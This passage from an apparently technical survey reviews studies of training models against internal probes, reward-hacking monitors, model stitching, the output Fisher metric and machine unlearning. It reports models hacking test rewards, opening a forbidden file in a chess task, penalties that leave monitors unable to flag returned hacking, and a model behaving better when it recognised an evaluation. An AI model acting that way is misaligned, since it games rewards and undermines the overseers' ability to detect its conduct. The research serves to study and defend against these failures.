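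Training with the attached score produced the behaviour the developers wanted, but it also destroyed the relation between the score and the concept. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, specifically the causal variant. The model's good behaviour is consistent with this, but the original probe could no longer have been used to confirm that behaviour.

The improvement carried over to a chess task that was not part of the training. The original model opened a forbidden file in 30% of attempts, and the ordinarily trained model did so in 99%. Models trained with an internal score opened it in at most 0.4%.

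In another experiment, where the score was for harmful answers, Fel and colleagues compared an earlier team's attached penalty with their own reward from a frozen copy of the model. The table gives the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, the share of safe questions the model still answered, and the AUROC of the original probe.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | Original probe |
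|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B, attached penalty | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, frozen reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.71 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, attached penalty | 0.19 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B, frozen reward | 0.01 | 86% | 0.85 |

The frozen reward reduced harmfulness further and kept the probe working, but the models refused more safe questions. Each setting was run with only one seed. The two methods also differ in more than where the gradient goes, so Fel and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They started with a loss computed from a frozen copy of the model, then added a penalty whose gradient passed through the original probe. On Mistral, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.67, and on Llama it dropped from 0.84 to 0.74, which is good evidence that the direct gradient degrades the probe's performance.

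More training made the damage worse. After 400 updates with the attached penalty on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still scored between 0.83 and 0.87. Probes at other layers also lost accuracy, although the training had not used them, so an unused probe at another layer is not a reliable backup.

In long runs with the frozen reward, the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but were useless. The probe still worked, but training had reached a kind of text where a low score no longer indicated a good answer, which is extremal Goodhart. Freezing the probe protects the measurement, but the developer still has to check what the model writes.

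### A small study of toxic replies

An earlier study had less consistent results. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained the small language model Gemma-3-1B to reply less offensively to offensive comments. In one method, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. No gradient passed through the probe. In the baseline, a separate text classifier picked the replies.

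| Which judge picked the replies | Toxic replies | Probes kept out of training | Probes trained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The last two columns are AUROCs. The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three versions improved. Surprisingly, probes worked worst on the model trained without one, so a fall in a probe's accuracy after training is not necessarily an example of Goodhart's law. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses, but they did not test this.

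The slightly higher toxicity with the probes could be regressional Goodhart, because picking the lowest-scoring of five replies also picks some whose toxicity the probe has underestimated. But each figure comes from 100 test comments and a single seed, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three replies and may be chance.

The other method fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments with an attached penalty, for one pass through the data. Toxicity rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The AUROC of the probes used in training was 0.942 to 0.958, slightly below the 0.974 without the penalty, and new probes did about as well as before. The penalty did little damage to the probes, but it also had little effect on behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that attached penalties don't damage probes.

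### Rewards and penalties over 720 steps

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a longer comparison with three seeds for each method. They trained the language model GPT-OSS-20B to solve programming problems in an environment with known flaws, which sometimes let it earn the reward for passing the tests without solving the problem. The original model almost never hacked the reward in this way, but reward hacking became common after ordinary reinforcement learning.

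They built their monitors before this training, from examples written by another model. One was a linear probe, and another used the difference between average activations. The third, called RET, compresses the history of the model's activations into a few numbers and uses one of them as a hacking score. The monitors stayed fixed while the model trained for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training. In the reward version, tokens (words or parts of words) that the monitor flagged lost reward, and heavily flagged answers lost their bonus for passing the tests. In the penalty version, the gradient passed through the monitor into the model.

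After training, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 278 known examples of hacking through each model and counted how many its monitor flagged at the original threshold.

| Monitor and method | Seeds in which hacking stayed low | Known examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RET, reward | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Linear probe, reward | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| RET, penalty | 0 of 3 | None |
| RET with a linear output, penalty | 2 of 3 | None |
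| Linear probe, penalty | 0 of 3 | None |
| Difference of averages, penalty | 0 of 3 | None |

With both rewards, the models also solved more new problems honestly than the original model or one with ordinary training. The RET penalties looked promising for about 300 steps, so researchers who stopped training then could have recommended them.

The row with two successful seeds shows why losing the measurement matters even when behaviour improves. The monitor did not flag known hacking in any of the three trained models, including the one that had gone back to hacking, so a developer using it could not have told the good models from the bad one. The developer in the first section whose hundred updates all pass the drift test has the same problem. In the seeds where hacking returned, the penalty had changed the score without lastingly changing the behaviour, which is the most harmful form of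 causal Goodhart.

An alarm with a fixed threshold can fail even when its score still separates hacking tokens from ordinary ones. After training with the RET penalty, RET still had an AUROC of about 0.99 for telling the two apart. Suppose hacking tokens scored 0.9 and ordinary ones 0.1 before training, and 0.3 and 0.01 after it. A threshold of 0.7 now catches no hacking tokens, but they still rank above all the ordinary ones, so the AUROC is 1. Lowering the threshold might then be enough, without a new probe. Ustaomeroglu and Qu propose testing this recalibration but have not yet done so.

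A geometric measure can fail as a training target without any Goodhart effect if it was a poor proxy from the start. This happened in a run that used the difference of averages as a reward. The monitor also flagged ordinary text, the reward fell to zero, and the run was stopped at step 90.

### Whether such training is worth the risk

The argument for training on internal scores is that it can change behaviour when other methods fail or cost too much. In the arithmetic experiment, discarding attempts where the model cheated worked in only one of three seeds. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B to reward the model for correcting or retracting its false claims. They estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing, while a strong AI judge with web search would have cost about $344,000.

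Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer of them. The rest came from a system around the model, in which other probes found likely errors and prompted the model to fix them. Results on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model made as many claims as before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. After 360 steps, the reward probes were about as good at choosing corrections from the trained model's activations as from the original's, though this result comes from only one seed. This looks like the benign regime that Maier and colleagues describe, in which optimising the proxy still helps, but more training might have ended it.

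Critics object that a developer who trains on an internal score gives up a way of finding out what the model is doing. Wehner and Fritz cite the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's name for training against interpretability tools, "The Most Forbidden Technique". Fel and colleagues reply that the damage is measurable and that refitting the probe usually repairs it. They add that ordinary training can also make models harder to monitor, so avoiding training on internal scores doesn't remove the risk. Probes did poorly after training with a text classifier, which supports this last point, although that was a single run.

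The reply is convincing for detached and frozen rewards in the runs they studied, where the original probe lost little accuracy. It is less convincing for attached penalties, because refitting a probe requires reliably labelled examples. In all these experiments, the researchers could label examples from the text or the image, for instance by checking whether the model opened the file, wrote something toxic or exploited the tests. Developers most want internal monitors for behaviour that is hard to recognise from outside, such as deception. For such behaviour, they may have no independent way to notice that the old probe has failed, and few reliable labels to train a new one. They could label examples from before the training, as Fel and colleagues did, but a new probe that recognises those examples may still miss the forms the behaviour takes in the trained model.

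## How should outputs be used as a check, and what do they miss?

When training may have broken the link between a geometric score and behaviour, researchers can check the network's outputs directly. Output measures such as the disagreement rate can show that two networks behave differently, but not which differences in their hidden layers affect those outputs. Model stitching and the output Fisher metric measure differences in hidden layers by their effect on the output.

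### Stitching two networks together

Csiszárik and colleagues used stitching to lower CKA without losing accuracy. Stitching joins the first layers of one network (the source) to the last layers of another (the receiver). Researchers train only the map between them, which is usually affine (linear plus a constant shift). The score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's own accuracy.

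An affine stitching map can undo the shear in the subtracting network from earlier sections. The original and sheared hidden layers have a CKA of only about 0.71, but the original readout still subtracts perfectly when it receives the sheared network's activations through this map. An affine map can also connect the subtracting network's hidden layer to the readout of the network that adds its inputs, and the stitched network adds perfectly. A successful stitch therefore shows that the source layer contains the information the receiving readout uses, in a form that an affine map can convert, but it does not show that the two networks compute the same function.

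It may not even show that the two layers are alike. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers. For each layer, they searched the same network for the most similar layer, which should be the layer itself. They then searched networks with other random seeds, where the most similar layer should be the one at the same depth. The table gives the share of correct answers.

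| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, other seed | Transformer, other seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted to activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Chance accuracy is 12.5% for ResNet-18 and 8.3% for the transformer. The first row shows the usual method, which trains the map on the correct labels. For a layer stitched to itself, training started from the identity map, which is already a perfect match, so the training must have caused the errors.

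A map trained on labels could succeed without any real similarity between the source and the receiver. If a late layer of the source already groups photographs by class, the map can send each group to any point that the receiver assigns to the right class, even if no photograph would normally put the receiver's activations there. Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to tell stitched activations from the receiver's normal ones, and in most cases the detectors separated the two completely. Grant and colleagues' steering example had the same flaw, because it worked through a unit that is normally inactive.

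The method in the second row avoids most of this by fitting the map to reproduce the receiver's own activations, without labels, and only then measuring accuracy. In tests like those of Ding and colleagues, its scores had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with differences in probe accuracy, compared with 0.63 to 0.99 for CKA. A map trained on labels can still rule out similarity, because if even that map fails, the receiver probably cannot use the source's representation.

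Stitching fitted to activations can still miss differences in what two networks rely on. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained one network on pictures with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. It did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures. They then stitched it into an ordinary network, using pictures that contained both the object and the pixels. Every version of stitching they tested gave a high similarity in the deep layers, although one network relied on the pixels and the other on the object.

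As a remedy, Athanasiadis and colleagues start from random noise and adjust the image until the source represents it almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. A receiver that relies on different features will probably respond to the two images differently. They fit the map on these artificial images, with the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and then test it on normal images. With this method, the pixel network's score quickly fell to chance, while the scores of ordinary networks with different seeds fell much less. This is the desired result, but Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check it against, and they studied only image classifiers.

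### The output Fisher metric

Stitching measures whether one network can use another's activations. The output Fisher metric measures how much a small change within one network matters. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* applies it to language models. If a small change δ to a hidden vector turns the next-word probabilities from p into p′, then

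KL(p ‖ p′) ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

J describes how the model's last hidden vector responds to small changes at the chosen layer. H is the covariance of the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word, weighted by each word's probability. G combines the two to measure how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction.

For example, suppose the subtracting network outputs the log-odds of answering "yes", and the output is currently 0, so "yes" has a probability of 50%. Adding (0.1, 0.1) to the hidden vector leaves the output unchanged, so this change has a size of 0. Adding (0.1, −0.1), which is just as long, raises the output to 0.2 and has a size of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005, where 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer at 50%. In the sheared network, the second change becomes (0.01, −0.01), which is ten times shorter, but its size is still 0.005 because it has the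 same effect on the output.

The approximation is very accurate for small changes. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt from 11 models, the measured change in output divided by the predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. In another test, the researcher made 303 deletions of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M. The metric's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in output, while the feature's activation before deletion had a rank correlation of 0.896.

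Predictions get worse for larger changes. The metric can also guide steering towards the directions that disturb other outputs least, and it predicts the size of this advantage. As the steering got stronger, the measured advantage fell from about 92% to 76% of the prediction. G also has to be recomputed for each prompt, since a direction that matters in one context may not matter in another.

The same paper compares ten language models by the distances between their next-word distributions for 200 pieces of text. These distances had an average rank correlation of 0.88 between models, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. The higher correlation is good evidence that the models behave alike, but it cannot show whether their hidden layers are alike because it is calculated only from outputs.

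The metric also gives zero weight to information that a model holds but does not currently use. In the subtracting network, the sum of the inputs has no effect on the output, so it does not count towards the metric, even though fine-tuning could turn the network into one that adds.

### How much geometry can behaviour reveal?

If behaviour reflected hidden geometry closely, developers could learn about a model's representations from its answers alone. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, tested this with eight open-weight language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 common English nouns. They collected over 17.5 million trials from two tasks borrowed from psychology:

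- Forced choice: the model sees a word and 16 others, and picks the two most closely related to it. After 313 trials per word, the model has compared it with every other word in the vocabulary exactly once.
- Free association: the model sees a word and produces five associated words. Each model did this 126 times per word.

Two words count as behaviourally similar if the model responds to them in similar ways. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated these similarities, and those from several references, with the cosines between the words' hidden vectors. The table gives the average correlations over models, layers and ways of extracting the vectors.

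| What they compared with a model's hidden states | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's hidden geometry was much easier to predict from other models' hidden states than from its own behaviour. The gap makes sense because the first row compares two sets of hidden states obtained with the same prompts, while choices are noisy and depend on the task. Free association did worse than forced choice partly because the model can answer with any word, so two cue words rarely share many responses.

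Schiekiera and colleagues say forced choice recovers about 58% of the alignment that the other models achieve, since 0.43 is 58% of 0.74. Measured by variance explained, it recovers only about a third. Forced choice did add some information specific to the model. When the team predicted hidden similarities for new words, adding both kinds of behaviour to the other references raised the variance explained from 56.9% to 58.7%.

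The correlation of 0.43 is evidence that hidden geometry and behaviour are related in ordinary models, but it is too low for either to replace the other. The study is also only correlational, so Schiekiera and colleagues suggest changing the activations and checking whether the choices shift as predicted.

### Models that appear to have forgotten

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data, such as private or copyrighted text, without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers usually judge it by the accuracy of the model's outputs, which should be low on the data to be forgotten and stay high on everything else. Many unlearning methods train the model to do badly on the data to be forgotten, so by Goodhart's law, low accuracy on that data may be a less reliable sign that its influence is gone.

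In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove one class from ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then froze the hidden layers and trained a new linear probe on all ten classes.

| Model | Forgotten class, output | Forgotten class, new probe | Other classes, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
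| Never trained on the class | 0% | 77.4% | 94.7% |
| Random labels | 0% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 91.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% | 92.9% |

Random-label unlearning trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten class, and SalUn does the same but changes only the most relevant weights. Judged by outputs alone, both methods remove the class completely, but a newly trained probe can still identify it almost as well as before unlearning.

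The second row is the control, a network that never trained on the class. A new probe can still recognise 77% of the pictures using the features this network learned from the other nine classes. The evidence that information remains after random labels and SalUn is therefore the 15-point gap above this control. SCRUB and NegGrad+ score below it, so this test gives no evidence that they kept anything the other classes could not have provided.

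Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the last layer. Unlearning mostly turned the forgotten class's output weights away from its features, which stayed clustered together. When they trained only the output weights, using random labels, accuracy was still 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, even though the hidden layers had not changed. Measuring these two accuracies is therefore not enough to distinguish this shortcut from real removal.

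Gao and colleagues then tied each class's output weights to the average features of that class, which blocks the shortcut. With an unlearning method called UNSIR, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class from 85.3% to 31.2%. The model's own accuracy on the class rose from 0.5% to 12.9%, so someone who looked only at outputs would have preferred the untied version, which kept more information about the class. The probe's 31.2% is also far below the 77.4% it reaches on a network that never saw the class. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it would be a defect if the aim were to reproduce such a network.

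Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained a larger set of controls, ten networks that never saw the forgotten class, and checked whether unlearned networks fell within the range of these ten. They also tried to reteach the class with only five pictures, and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until accuracy on it reached 90%. Before this relearning, every unlearned network in the table had at most 0.02% accuracy on the forgotten class.

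| Model | CKA with the ten controls | New probe | Relearned the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Never trained on the class | 0.800 | 45.1% | 7 of 10, in 44–48 epochs |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% | 3 of 3, in 25–35 epochs |
| POUR-D | 0.630 | 70.2% | 2 of 3, in 15–16 epochs |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% | 3 of 3, in 4–5 epochs |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% | 0 of 3 |

SSD and POUR-D are the clearest cases of hidden information. They relearned the forgotten class sooner than the controls and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the controls. SCRUB relearned it fastest, but its accuracy on the other classes dropped to 0%, so it was probably just assigning almost every picture to the forgotten class.

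Yong and colleagues reasonably treat a CKA outside the controls' range (0.777 to 0.836) as a sign that a method has not matched retraining. But a low CKA does not show that the network still holds the forgotten information. Amnesiac is by far the least similar to the controls, yet it never relearned the class. SCRUB has a lower CKA than SSD, but a probe recovers the class from SCRUB no better than from a control. CKA detects a difference, as it did in Tonmoy's study of drift, but interpreting that difference requires other tests.

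Controls also do not transfer between studies. Both papers used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, but a probe on a network that had never trained on the class scored 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' study and 45.1% in Yong and colleagues'. Differences in the networks' initial training and in how the researchers fitted the probes may explain the gap. Yong and colleagues' SSD network would wrongly appear to hold no extra information if we compared it with Gao and colleagues' control.

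In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) applied a series of 100 unlearning requests to the language model Yi-6B, covering paper abstracts and computer code. For each request, they trained the model to become worse at predicting the text. They then fine-tuned it briefly on the same text to see whether its performance recovered.

| Learning rate | Forgotten text: before, after, relearned | Other text: before, after, relearned | Drift after unlearning |
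|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, about 0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, about 0%, 1.8% | 133 |

Drift here is the average distance that the layers' activations moved within a plane fitted to the original model. Judging by their outputs, both models looked ruined after unlearning, but their drift differed by more than a factor of ten. Before any retraining, drift correctly indicated which model would recover. This is a good use of geometry, although the learning rate alone would have supported the same guess.

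The recovery is less clear as evidence about forgotten knowledge. The first model also lost nearly all its ability on other text, so brief training may mainly have repaired a broken model. Xu and colleagues also retrained it on the forgotten text itself, so some of the performance could be new learning. A stricter test is to retrain on unrelated text. With a method that changes only selected weights, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is appropriate because someone with the original text might recover more.

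Whether output tests failed in these studies depends on what a developer wanted to know. If users can only send pictures to a classifier and read its answers, the developer may need only a network that never names the forgotten class. The developer also needs to know what the network could do after fine-tuning if anyone can download the weights, and its current outputs are a poor guide to that.

### Finite tests, and models that recognise them

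Even when a claim is only about present outputs, testing covers only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent tests. Its failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar requests. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the tests, which is doubtful if someone is searching for inputs that make the model fail.

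Outputs are a less reliable check if the model behaves better because it recognises a test. Anthropic's system card for its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an example. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial. When researchers used steering to suppress internal representations connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

The result suggests that ordinary output tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so the increase may not come entirely from the model's failure to recognise the test. But without looking inside the model, the researchers would have had trouble investigating whether recognising a test changed its behaviour, because it might have recognised any output test they ran.

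### A validation procedure

Before relying on a geometric measure, a developer can check it against behaviour in six steps. The unlearning experiments show why each is necessary.

1. **State the functional claim.** "The network has forgotten aeroplanes" could mean that it never answers "aeroplane", that no probe can recognise one, or that the network is slow to relearn them. A claim that a developer can test would be: "Given five pictures of aeroplanes, this network takes at least as long to relearn the class as a network that never trained on it." The claim should also specify which inputs it covers and whether other people can change the weights.

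2. **Choose an output test that played no part in tuning.** Accuracy on the forgotten class is a weak test if the unlearning method trained the network to lower it. The speed of relearning is better, as long as nobody used it to pick the method or its settings. For a model that might recognise tests, some of the inputs should come from real use.

3. **Calibrate the measure on models with known differences.** In this case, the developer needs some networks that certainly trained on the class and some that certainly did not. It also helps to include networks that someone has damaged in an unrelated way, because these would reveal that a low CKA can have other causes. The differences should be about as small as those the developer hopes to detect. ReSi and the work of Ding and colleagues both showed that a score can separate very different networks and still be nearly useless for ranking similar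 ones.

4. **Include matched controls.** Yong and colleagues put an eleventh network that had never trained on the class through the same six geometric tests as the unlearned ones. It passed five, and the sixth was inconclusive, so the tests do not simply flag every network. Ten controls are still rather few. If a developer flags any network that scores below all ten, an ordinary retrained network has a 1 in 11 chance of a false alarm. It takes 19 controls to reduce this to 1 in 20, and using several tests raises it again. The ten controls took less than one GPU-hour in total, but retraining a large language model even once may cost too much. If the unwanted data came in only during fine-tuning, Yong and colleagues suggest repeating just the fine-tuning without it.

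5. **Intervene.** Suppose a probe can still recognise aeroplanes. The developer can remove the directions the probe uses, remove the same number of random directions from a copy, and compare how quickly the two networks relearn the class. If they relearn equally fast, the probe has probably not found the information that makes relearning easy. The output Fisher metric would be a poor way to choose the directions here, because the network's present outputs may not depend on them at all.

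6. **Repeat the checks after any training that could affect the measure.** This includes training on the measure itself, and also ordinary fine-tuning, which can change a probe's accuracy without anyone intending it. The developer should refit the probe, measure the controls again and set a new threshold. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, the old thresholds caught none of the known examples of hacking after training with a penalty. The output test may need replacing too, because it no longer counts as independent once someone has used its results to choose between models.
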